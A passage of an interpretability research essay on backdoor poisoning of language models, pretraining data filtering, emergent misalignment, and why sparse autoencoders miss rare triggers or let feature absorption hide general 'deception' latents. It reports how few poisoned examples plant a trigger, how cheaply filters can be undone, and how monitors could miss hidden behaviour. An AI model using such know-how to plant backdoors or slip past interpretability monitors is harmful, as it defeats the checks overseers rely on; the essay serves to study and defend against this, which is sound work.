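Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 250 poisoned examples, *L* can't exceed 0.14 with any amount of clean data.

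The image classifier is the clearest example of a model learning a trigger without separating it from its context. The poisoned images showed only the digits 0 to 4. Without clean data, the patch made the network classify almost any of those digits as a 7, but it rarely did so for 5, 6, 8 or 9. The network behaved as if "low digit with a patch" were a single concept. When training included low digits without the patch, the network behaved as if the patch were a separate concept, and the patch also made it classify digits that the team had never poisoned as 7s.

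By the same reasoning, a rare concept that always appears in one context may merge with that context even if the model sees it thousands of times. For example, if only one kind of manual describes a dangerous technique, the technique could merge with the manual's style. Harmless manuals in the same style would help the model separate the two. Ordinary pretraining text is so varied that it probably supplies much of this contrast, which may be why Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked without specially matched clean data.

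The effect has limits. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German trigger. When poisoned examples were already a very small share of the data, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. The optimiser also mattered. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, never learned the German trigger when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam. The regression model doesn't account for this failure or explain why 50,000 poisoned examples taught Gemma the trigger without any clean data. The language experiments used only these two small models and nearly always trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole network.

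### Are backdoors too easy a test?

Backdoors are arguably among the easiest rare concepts for a model to learn. A trigger is usually an exact phrase that appears nowhere else, and the same striking change always follows it. By contrast, a concept such as "this code contains a deliberately hidden flaw" has no fixed wording. Its examples may have little in common on the surface, and recognising it may improve the model's predictions only slightly.

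Research on subtler kinds of poison supports this objection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes attacks that use comments in public discussions to make a model prefer one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference shifted gradually with the amount of poison:

| Poisoned share of tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
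|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |

Using a hundred times more poisoned tokens produced about six times the effect. At the highest rate, the small model kept about 40% of the shift after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The share and the number of poisoned tokens rise together in this table, so we can't tell from it which of them matters.

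*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* argues that the share of poisoned examples in the training data matters for attacks on a model's attitudes, such as making it fonder of Catholicism when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. This result would be expected if only the share mattered, but also if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the full effect.

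The evidence is stronger for poison that has no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a random fraction ε of the training data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* depended on the model's size and the stage of training. This makes sense because clean and poisoned examples push the model toward different outputs on the same inputs. A trigger limits the poison to a small set of inputs on which clean data almost never contradicts it.

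In Halder and colleagues' simplified theoretical model, a limit on how much any extreme example can count protects the learner from rare, influential examples. A tighter limit reduces the influence of poisoned examples, but also discards real information that only rare examples contain.

The backdoor experiments therefore show that a model can learn something that makes up a tiny share of its data. They are much weaker evidence about concepts that are both rare and vague. To learn one of those, a model may need many more examples, varied enough to show what they have in common.

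### What models lose when developers remove dangerous text

Dangerous knowledge consists of many separate facts, so it is harder than a trigger to learn from a few examples. Researchers studying dangerous knowledge have mostly removed text before pretraining to see what the model no longer learns, rather than adding rare examples.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents flagged for their connection to biological threats. They then tested the models on related but relatively harmless biology. When the models scored each possible answer separately, those trained without the flagged documents did no better than chance, though their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

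The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no focus on biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. The circuit-broken models must therefore have kept the knowledge, while the filtered ones had largely never learned it. The same comparison could help an auditor whose tools find no sign of a concept, because an ability that returns after a little unrelated training must already have been in the model.

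Even 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of what these models saw in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would take less than $100 of computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. The text may be the bigger obstacle, because O'Brien and colleagues report that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

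Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models that predict protein sequences, with up to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins closed the gap for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. In that model, about 78% of the loss in sequence prediction came from a single family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best.

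Methods stronger than filtering alone make relearning slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data and also interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

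Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold reduction in computing power. Filtering was also very sensitive to labelling mistakes, which suggests models can learn a fair amount from the few relevant passages a filter misses.

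Rathi and Radford also used linear probes to look for medical concepts in the filtered models. The results are some of the most direct evidence that rare concepts can merge. Probes could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models mainly distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. If so, a model might represent that a question concerns dangerous biology, but not which danger. A monitor that only flags the subject could still work, but one that must separate harmless from dangerous topics within the same field might fail.

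This merging resulted from removing nearly all the relevant text, and it may not happen with knowledge that is merely rare. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also still answer biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

### How common concepts become stronger

Models need less precise information to behave badly than to carry out a dangerous procedure. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering training data works better against specialist knowledge than against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Tice and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They gave 6.9-billion-parameter models a choice between a safe and a misaligned action. A model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced this only to 31%, while adding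 invented documents about well-behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%.

Frequency can still affect how clearly a model represents a common concept. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers to represent 12 features in four dimensions and made some features rare. The rarer these were, the more their directions overlapped with others. The team then trained 1-billion-parameter language models on clean web text, with or without text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. When 4chan text made up a quarter of the data, linear probes on the model's attention heads detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average, and more heads had especially accurate probes. This agrees with the toy models, but the improvement is small, and even the model trained only on clean text learned a good deal about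 toxicity.

Later training can strengthen a concept far beyond what its frequency in pretraining would suggest. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on about 6,000 examples of insecure code could make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues linked this effect to a few features for misaligned characters and found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it.

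So little data could have such a broad effect because a general feature can grow quickly even if it plays a minor part in each example. Suppose each of the 6,000 examples pushes the model's weights by one unit in a direction specific to that example, and by a tenth of a unit in a direction they all share, such as one for writing by someone who means harm. If the specific pushes are in random directions, they mostly cancel and total only about √6,000, or 77 units, while the shared pushes total 600.

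This requires the model to have a suitable feature already. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read identical answers, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects. Removing the shared directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned without any fine-tuning.

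The experiment covers one model, and removing the directions also prevented it from learning the narrow task, so the directions may do more than represent character. Other results also suggest that the model's state before fine-tuning matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterward. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features to web stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The form of the fine-tuning data evidently matters as well as its subject.

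Pretraining frequency may still affect how far the misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments on artificial tasks that each had a normal and a misaligned version. Misalignment learned in one area spread further to others if the model had seen more of the misaligned version in pretraining, but the amount made almost no difference when the task was easy. A model may need many examples to form a general feature for something difficult, and only a few to strengthen it afterwards.

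Fine-tuning might also blur concepts that a model learned to distinguish in pretraining. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently, in addition to making a dark character more prominent. If so, a model could come to treat liars, bullies and jokers more alike, even though all three are common in its training data.

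## Why do sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts?

A language model can learn a backdoor trigger that appears only once per billion tokens. A sparse autoencoder has a different objective, which is to reconstruct the model's activations from a limited set of latents. A latent for a rare concept barely improves the average reconstruction, so the autoencoder may have no latent for a concept that the model stores well. Common concepts may take up all the latents, or the rare concept may provide too few examples to train one.

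### What one latent is worth

For each token, the model produces an activation vector *x*. The dictionary approximates it with a vector *x̂*, a sum of latent directions of length 1, each multiplied by that latent's activation *f*ᵢ, which is zero or more. Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the total activation to the loss and so keeps most latents at zero. Templeton and colleagues used an equivalent form of this loss to train their dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet.

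Consider one feature that is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, always with strength *a*, and whose direction overlaps with no other. If the dictionary has no latent for it, each of those tokens adds *a*² to the loss. If a latent points in the right direction and has activation *f*, the token adds (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* instead. This is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, where it equals λ*a* − λ²/4. The latent therefore saves *a*² − λ*a* + λ²/4, or (*a* − λ/2)², each time the feature appears. Averaged over all tokens, this is

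gain = *p*(*a* − λ/2)²

If *a* is above λ/2, the gain is positive however small *p* is, so the penalty rules out weak features but not rare ones. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, which means a latent gives a positive gain for any feature stronger than 2.5. They also scaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation would have a length of 64, and the 2.5 threshold would be about 4% of that.

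A popular alternative, the TopK dictionary, has no penalty and instead keeps only the *k* most active latents on each token. A new latent displaces the weakest of these. If the displaced latent has strength *b*, the gain is *p*(*a*² − *b*²), so rarity again shrinks the gain without removing it.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a related result for dictionaries with at least as many latents as there are features. As the features become extremely sparse, a dictionary that recovers all of them minimises the training loss, because nearly every input then contains only one feature, with no interference from others. The theorem assumes that all the features become rare together and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. At most 2*m* directions in *m* dimensions can meet the second condition, which is 8,192 in a model as wide as Gaperon-8B, so the theorem does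 not cover a very crowded model.

### Two concepts and one free latent

Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than models have concepts, so a positive gain is not enough. The concept's gain also has to be larger than those of the concepts competing for the same latent. Suppose λ is 2 and a dictionary has one latent left for two candidates:

| Concept | Active on | Strength | Gain per active token | Gain per million tokens |
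|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 1 token in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Trigger phrase | 1 token in 1,000,000 | 11 | 100 | 100 |

The trigger phrase is nearly four times as strong as Roman numerals, and a latent for it would save 25 times as much loss whenever it appeared. Even so, the overall gain from a latent for Roman numerals is 40 times larger. For the trigger to have the larger gain, its strength would have to be above 64, more than 21 times that of Roman numerals. In general, the strength of a concept that is *r* times rarer must exceed λ/2 by √*r* times as much to have the same gain.

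Frequency will usually determine which concepts get latents, because frequencies in text vary by factors of millions, while no feature can be much stronger than the whole activation that contains it. Even if rare features were three times as strong as common ones, this would offset only about a ninefold difference in frequency. The conflict between Liu and colleagues' toy networks and Guo and colleagues' over whether common or rare features have longer vectors therefore matters less for dictionaries than it first seemed.

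The formula also treats the feature as isolated, which flatters the rare concept. If latents for Latin and for unusual words already reconstruct most of the trigger's vector and leave an error of length 3, a new latent for the remainder saves 4 per active token instead of 100. (A specific latent can also save penalty by letting a general one stay silent, which is the cause of feature absorption.)

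### Why rare latents learn slowly

Even a dictionary with enough latents for every concept could miss the rare ones, because training adjusts a latent's direction only on tokens where the latent is active. The gradient averaged over all tokens is proportional to *p* times the error in the direction, and it also grows with the feature's strength. With plain gradient descent, the latent for a concept a thousand times rarer than another of equal strength would need a thousand times as many steps to get equally close to its correct direction. The trigger phrase in the table is stronger than Roman numerals, which makes its gradient about 18 times larger on each active token, so its latent would need about 55 times as many steps as the one for Roman numerals.

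Most dictionaries are trained with Adam, which narrows this gap. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which for a rarely active latent is roughly proportional to √*p*. The step is then proportional to *p*/√*p* = √*p*, so the rarer of the two equally strong concepts is learned about 32 times more slowly, rather than 1,000 times.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, proved this kind of slowdown for a whole dictionary. If *K* features have frequencies proportional to 1/*i*^α, where *i* is the rank, the slowest direction takes at least *K*^α times as long as the fastest under plain gradient descent, and at least *K*^(α/2) times as long under a simplified version of Adam. For 16,384 features and α = 1, these factors are 16,384 and 128. The proofs assume that the dictionary already has the right activations for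 every token, but a real dictionary has to learn these too, from the same few examples.

Longer training might let a slow latent learn its concept, but some latents stop learning first. A latent that is inactive on every token, which researchers call dead, gets no gradient from this loss and can't recover. Latents for rare concepts are probably more likely to die. Before a latent has learned its concept's direction, interference makes it weakly active on unrelated tokens. This activity only adds to the loss, so training reduces it. For a rare concept, the unrelated tokens can far outnumber the real examples, so the latent may become inactive on every token before it has learned anything.

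### How common must a concept be?

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept had to be before their sparse autoencoders had a latent for it. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming it and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then described each latent from texts that activated it, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists in general would not qualify as singling out Richard Feynman, but it would narrowly qualify if it said "especially" Feynman.

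Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the cut-off was similar in all four categories. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were still alive:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Frequency at which half of concepts have a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | just under 1 token in 1 million |
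| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

Under Zipf's law, the gain formula predicts roughly this result. If all concepts are equally strong and the most common one is active on nearly every token, the concept of rank *N* is active on about one token in *N*. A dictionary with *N* live latents should then represent concepts as rare as that. In practice, the chance that a concept had a latent rose gradually with its frequency, with no sharp cutoff. Differences in strength would explain this, since doubling *a* − λ/2 offsets a fourfold drop in frequency.

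The study has several weaknesses. The team estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name as a separate word, so the verb "lead" counted as a mention of the metal. A concept whose latent was only the sixth most active would have counted as missing. Most importantly, the team trained the dictionaries on text much like Sonnet's training data, so the study can't separate the effect of a concept being rare in the dictionaries' training data from the effect of it being rare in Sonnet's.

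The dictionary probably causes at least part of the gap. Sonnet could name every London borough, although about 40% of them had no latent in the dictionary. In Antoun and colleagues' experiment, adding Gaperon's trigger phrases to the dictionary's training data improved detection of those phrases.

### Do rare latents reappear in a second run?

Whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept is also a matter of degree. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn somewhat different latents, and the rarest latents differ most. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize total similarity, measuring the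 similarity of two latents as the dot product of their directions after scaling each to length 1.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Even the rarest latents match better than chance, since the best match among this many random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.16. But pairs with similarities of 0.34 to 0.58 had quite different meanings. A language model that compared descriptions of the two latents rated their likeness at about 4 out of 10 for these pairs, compared with 8 for pairs above 0.58. The table probably understates the problem, because its rarest latents had at least 50 or so activations during training and it leaves out every concept that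 never got a latent.

Song and colleagues also trained a dictionary with only 80 latents on artificial data with ten groups of 80 features, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. A group's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.4. By that rule, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest, which is a tenth as common, gets one or two. Dividing the latents in proportion to frequency would give the rarest group almost three. The gain formula would give all 80 to the most common group. The actual division is less extreme than that, probably because one latent can partly cover several features.

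A latent that doesn't reappear when a sparse autoencoder is retrained may still correspond to something in the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Yet as a group, the unstable latents from one run spanned much the same part of the activation space as those from another. Different runs seem to divide the same region into different latents. If so, the dictionary can reconstruct the rare concepts in that region, but no single latent reliably represents any one of them.

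The descriptions of the unstable latents mostly concerned surface patterns such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them but in only 11% of descriptions of stable latents. This is worrying for anyone searching for backdoors, because a trigger phrase is also a surface pattern. However, a latent active on 0.18% of tokens is still thousands of times more common than the Gaperon trigger.

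More data makes dictionaries more reproducible but barely improves reconstruction, the usual measure of quality. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, an open model. In one design, only 2% of latents closely matched a latent in the reference after 5 million tokens, rising to 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million. The paper does not separate rare latents from common ones, but the gain formula would lead us to expect this contrast. A concept that appears once per million tokens appears only about five times in 5 million tokens, and missing it adds almost nothing to the average error.

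### Tests with known features

Nobody has a full list of the features that a dictionary should find in a real model, so researchers can instead construct artificial activations from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature.

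A TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but only 43% when their frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. Nearly all the features it recovered in the second case were among the most common. If it had recovered them strictly in order of frequency, the cut-off would have been at about one input in 1,100. This is good evidence that unequal frequencies can make a dictionary miss rare features even when it has enough latents. Three other designs recovered 7–9% of the features when frequencies were unequal, but rarity can't be the main reason they missed so many, because they recovered almost none when all the features were equally common.

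The test is unusually hard, however. Ignoring constants, the compressed sensing formula gives 20 × log(3,200/20), or about 100, as the number of dimensions needed to separate 20 active features out of 3,200, and the model has only 100. A dictionary might recover more of the rare features in a less crowded model.

All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the unequal case, so nobody could have told from this score that most of the features were missing. Scores on real models may be no more informative. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with some parts fixed at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for how well people could interpret their latents using automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries.

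*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together or are special cases of others. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than the features they try to capture. The best autoencoder design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations reached 0.97. The activations therefore contained information that a probe could read but no single latent captured cleanly.

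Neither score measures rare features, though. The first compares each latent with the feature it matches best, so a feature without a latent does not lower the score. The second covers only the 4,096 most common features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that dictionaries of this width learn roughly those 4,096 features and leave out the other 12,288. This is reasonable given the gain formula, because the features' average strengths range only from 5 down to 4, while their frequencies differ by a factor of hundreds. But even the rarest feature is active on about one sample in 2,000, so it appears about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. The benchmark therefore tests the effect of having too few latents rather than too few examples.

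Vafaii and colleagues used the same artificial features but gave the dictionary 16,384 latents, one per feature. Their method, which aims to learn rare and common features at the same speed, detected the rarest quarter of features better than standard dictionaries did. This fits the idea that dictionaries miss rare features because they learn them slowly, but the method also computes its activations differently, which may explain some of the improvement.

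Labelled photographs offer a compromise between artificial features and real models, because people have recorded which concepts each image contains. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes. Dictionaries of every size matched these attributes much less well than linear probes did, even with up to three latents combined per attribute. Wider dictionaries did not always help. For two of the four designs on one image model, the match was best with 256 or 512 latents and then declined, and the paper suggests that the larger dictionaries overfitted the small dataset.

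Some failures in these photographs look like merging. The latents for "orange upperparts" picked out orange birds, including ones that were orange only underneath. Only one failure, on "purple underparts", points to rarity. The paper does not report how well dictionaries match attributes of different frequencies, so the overall gap between dictionaries and probes is not evidence about rarity.

### A calculation for one trigger per billion tokens

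In Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment, a 13-billion-parameter model learned the rarest trigger from 250 documents among 260 billion tokens, or about one occurrence per 1.04 billion tokens. By Templeton and colleagues' frequency threshold, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including that trigger. We calculated this figure by combining two experiments that were run on different models.

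That is almost 90 times as many live latents as in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. If 65% of the latents died again, the dictionary would have to start with about 3 billion. Each latent has one vector for reading the activations and another for rebuilding them. At a width of 5,120, which is typical for a model with 13 billion parameters, even a billion latents would need about 10 trillion parameters, roughly 800 times as many as the model itself.

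The dictionary would also need far more data than usual. A random sample of 100 billion tokens would contain the trigger about 100 times. A sample of 500 million tokens, the amount Song and colleagues used, would have a 62% chance of not containing it.

Diluting an attacker's documents affects the dictionary much more than the model. The backdoor worked about equally well in Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, but the rule would require only about 48 million live latents for the smallest, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, compared with a billion for the largest. Halving the frequency of the attacker's documents halves the gain from a latent for the trigger, while the gains for common concepts stay the same.

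This estimate could be wrong by a large factor because it extends the rule almost 90-fold beyond the range that Templeton and colleagues measured, and their concepts were ordinary single words in one model from 2024. A trigger might have an unusually strong direction because it changes everything the model writes next. By the gain formula, its strength would have to exceed λ/2 by about nine times as much as a typical concept's does before the 34-million-latent dictionary could learn it.

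Gaperon is a counterexample to any strict reading of the rule. Antoun and colleagues' dictionaries had only 32,768 latents, so the rule would give them a 50% chance of including concepts that occur about once per 33,000 tokens. Yet one dictionary, trained without any examples of the trigger phrases, had a latent that detected the French phrase with an F1 of 0.82. It may have been a broader latent that also responded to the phrase. An auditor who already knows the phrase can find such a latent by testing every latent in the dictionary, but an auditor who doesn't might never guess what it detects.

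The count of live latents is also hard to interpret for such rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. A perfect latent for a trigger that appears once per billion tokens would have about a 99% chance of being counted as dead. Anyone who discarded dead latents to save space would then lose it.

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each sparse autoencoder design can detect only concepts with certain shapes. A latent in the standard ReLU design responds on one side of a flat boundary, so it fails on a concept that such a boundary can't separate from the rest. TopK dictionaries allow the same number of active latents for every input, so they have trouble when some concepts need many more dimensions than others. Even a common concept can lack a clean latent if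 it has the wrong shape, and more data or a billion latents might not fix this.

The most important uncertainty is what counts as one occurrence. The trigger phrase appears about once per billion tokens, but the poisoned documents make up 0.00016% of the text, or one token in 625,000. If a feature stays active from the trigger through the gibberish that follows, it could be active on hundreds of tokens per document. It might then be frequent enough for even the smallest of the three Sonnet dictionaries to have a latent for it. But that latent would probably also respond to ordinary gibberish, so an auditor could learn from it what the backdoor does but not which phrase triggers it.

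## Does feature absorption hide the rare concept or the general one?

A dictionary can have a latent for a concept and still fail to detect it. Suppose one latent responds to deceptive statements in general, and another responds only to a coding assistant's false claims that its tests passed. Both should be active on such a claim, because it is also a deceptive statement. Sometimes only the specific latent is active, a failure called feature absorption. This mainly damages detectors for general concepts. Rare concepts have a different problem. If a rare kind of deception has no latent of its own, the dictionary can at best register it as deception in general.

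### Why the general latent falls silent

Call the general concept the parent and the specific one the child. Suppose that each adds a vector of length 1 to the activations, and that the two vectors are at right angles. A false claim about tests then produces their sum, which has a length of √2, or about 1.41. With an L1 penalty of λ per unit of activation, a dictionary can reconstruct this sum in two ways:

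| Arrangement | Parent latent | Child latent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each latent has its own concept's direction | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| The child latent points halfway between the two | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both arrangements reconstruct the sum perfectly, apart from the slight shrinkage the penalty causes. The second lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ each time the child appears and leaves it unchanged on other deceptive statements, where the parent latent works as before.

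If the child appears on a fraction *q* of tokens, the average saving is 0.59λ*q*. A child that appears on one token in 10,000 therefore creates 100 times as much pressure towards absorption as one that appears on one in a million. A rare child with its own latent could still stop its parent from firing on the child's tokens if training lasted long enough.

Training similarly favors absorption in TopK dictionaries, because using one latent instead of two frees a slot for another concept. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove both results for two concepts at right angles. In an earlier proof, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) find that absorption reduces the loss by a full λ per appearance, because they let the child latent's direction grow to a length of √2 without penalty.

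Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a dictionary trained on four artificial features. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all four. The team then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, appear only alongside another active on 25%. The latent for the more common feature became inactive whenever the rarer one was present, while the latents for the other two features still worked perfectly.

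Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied between inputs, its latent activated at only 0.22 on a typical input containing both features, and not at all if the parent was somewhat weaker than usual. In another test, where 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent, the parent latent's activation on inputs with both features fell from 1 to 0.67. A monitor that raises an alarm only above a fixed threshold could miss such cases even though the latent is active.

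### "Starts with S", except for "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not respond to "short", even though a linear probe could read the first letter from the model's activations and the model could spell the word.

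A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the S probe's direction as the main latent's was, but its activation was about five times as large. So it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" signal as the main latent normally would.

The team then switched off the active latents one at a time and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct letter. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S component from that latent's direction, switching the latent off made almost no difference. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the dictionary had stored in a latent for a single word.

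Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Their measure was conservative because it counted only cases in which the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest.

Absorption may also make it harder to change a model's behaviour through its latents. The team tried to make Gemma give a wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the correct letter and activating another. This worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would explain some of these failures, because switching off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing. Switching off a single "deception" latent might fail to suppress deception for the same reason.

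### How common is absorption?

The standard measure of absorption comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. For each word whose first letter a probe identifies correctly, the absorption score is the share of the reconstructed first-letter signal that comes from latents other than the main ones. If the main latents contribute 3 units and the others contribute 1, the score is 0.25. If the main latents account for the whole signal in the model's activations, the score is zero. The overall score is the average across words.

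This version covers every layer and includes partial absorption, which the original measure left out. However, under the benchmark's listed settings, any other active latent that points even slightly in the probe's direction counts as absorbing. Some of the score may therefore reflect ordinary interference.

Jin and colleagues used the benchmark's code to compare dictionaries with 65,536 latents, of which about 100 were active per token. They describe their score as the rate at which the general latent fails while a more specific one is active:

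| Model and layer | Batch TopK | OrtSAE | C²R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 10.9% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 14.7% | 9.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Batch TopK is a common design that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens. OrtSAE adds a penalty on latents that point in similar directions, and C²R is the team's own method. Matryoshka dictionaries train nested groups of latents. These last three methods reduced absorption in every model. Training on more data did not reduce it. A Batch TopK dictionary trained on a billion tokens instead of 500 million still had an absorption rate of 21.5% at layer 12 of Gemma.

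The rate for Llama is about 20 times that for Qwen, and Jin and colleagues do not explain why. A rate that varies this much between models for something as simple as a first letter is a poor guide to the rate for deception. Each first letter also covers thousands of words, and every word has exactly one, while the kinds of deception are fewer and less clear-cut.

### Which concept goes missing?

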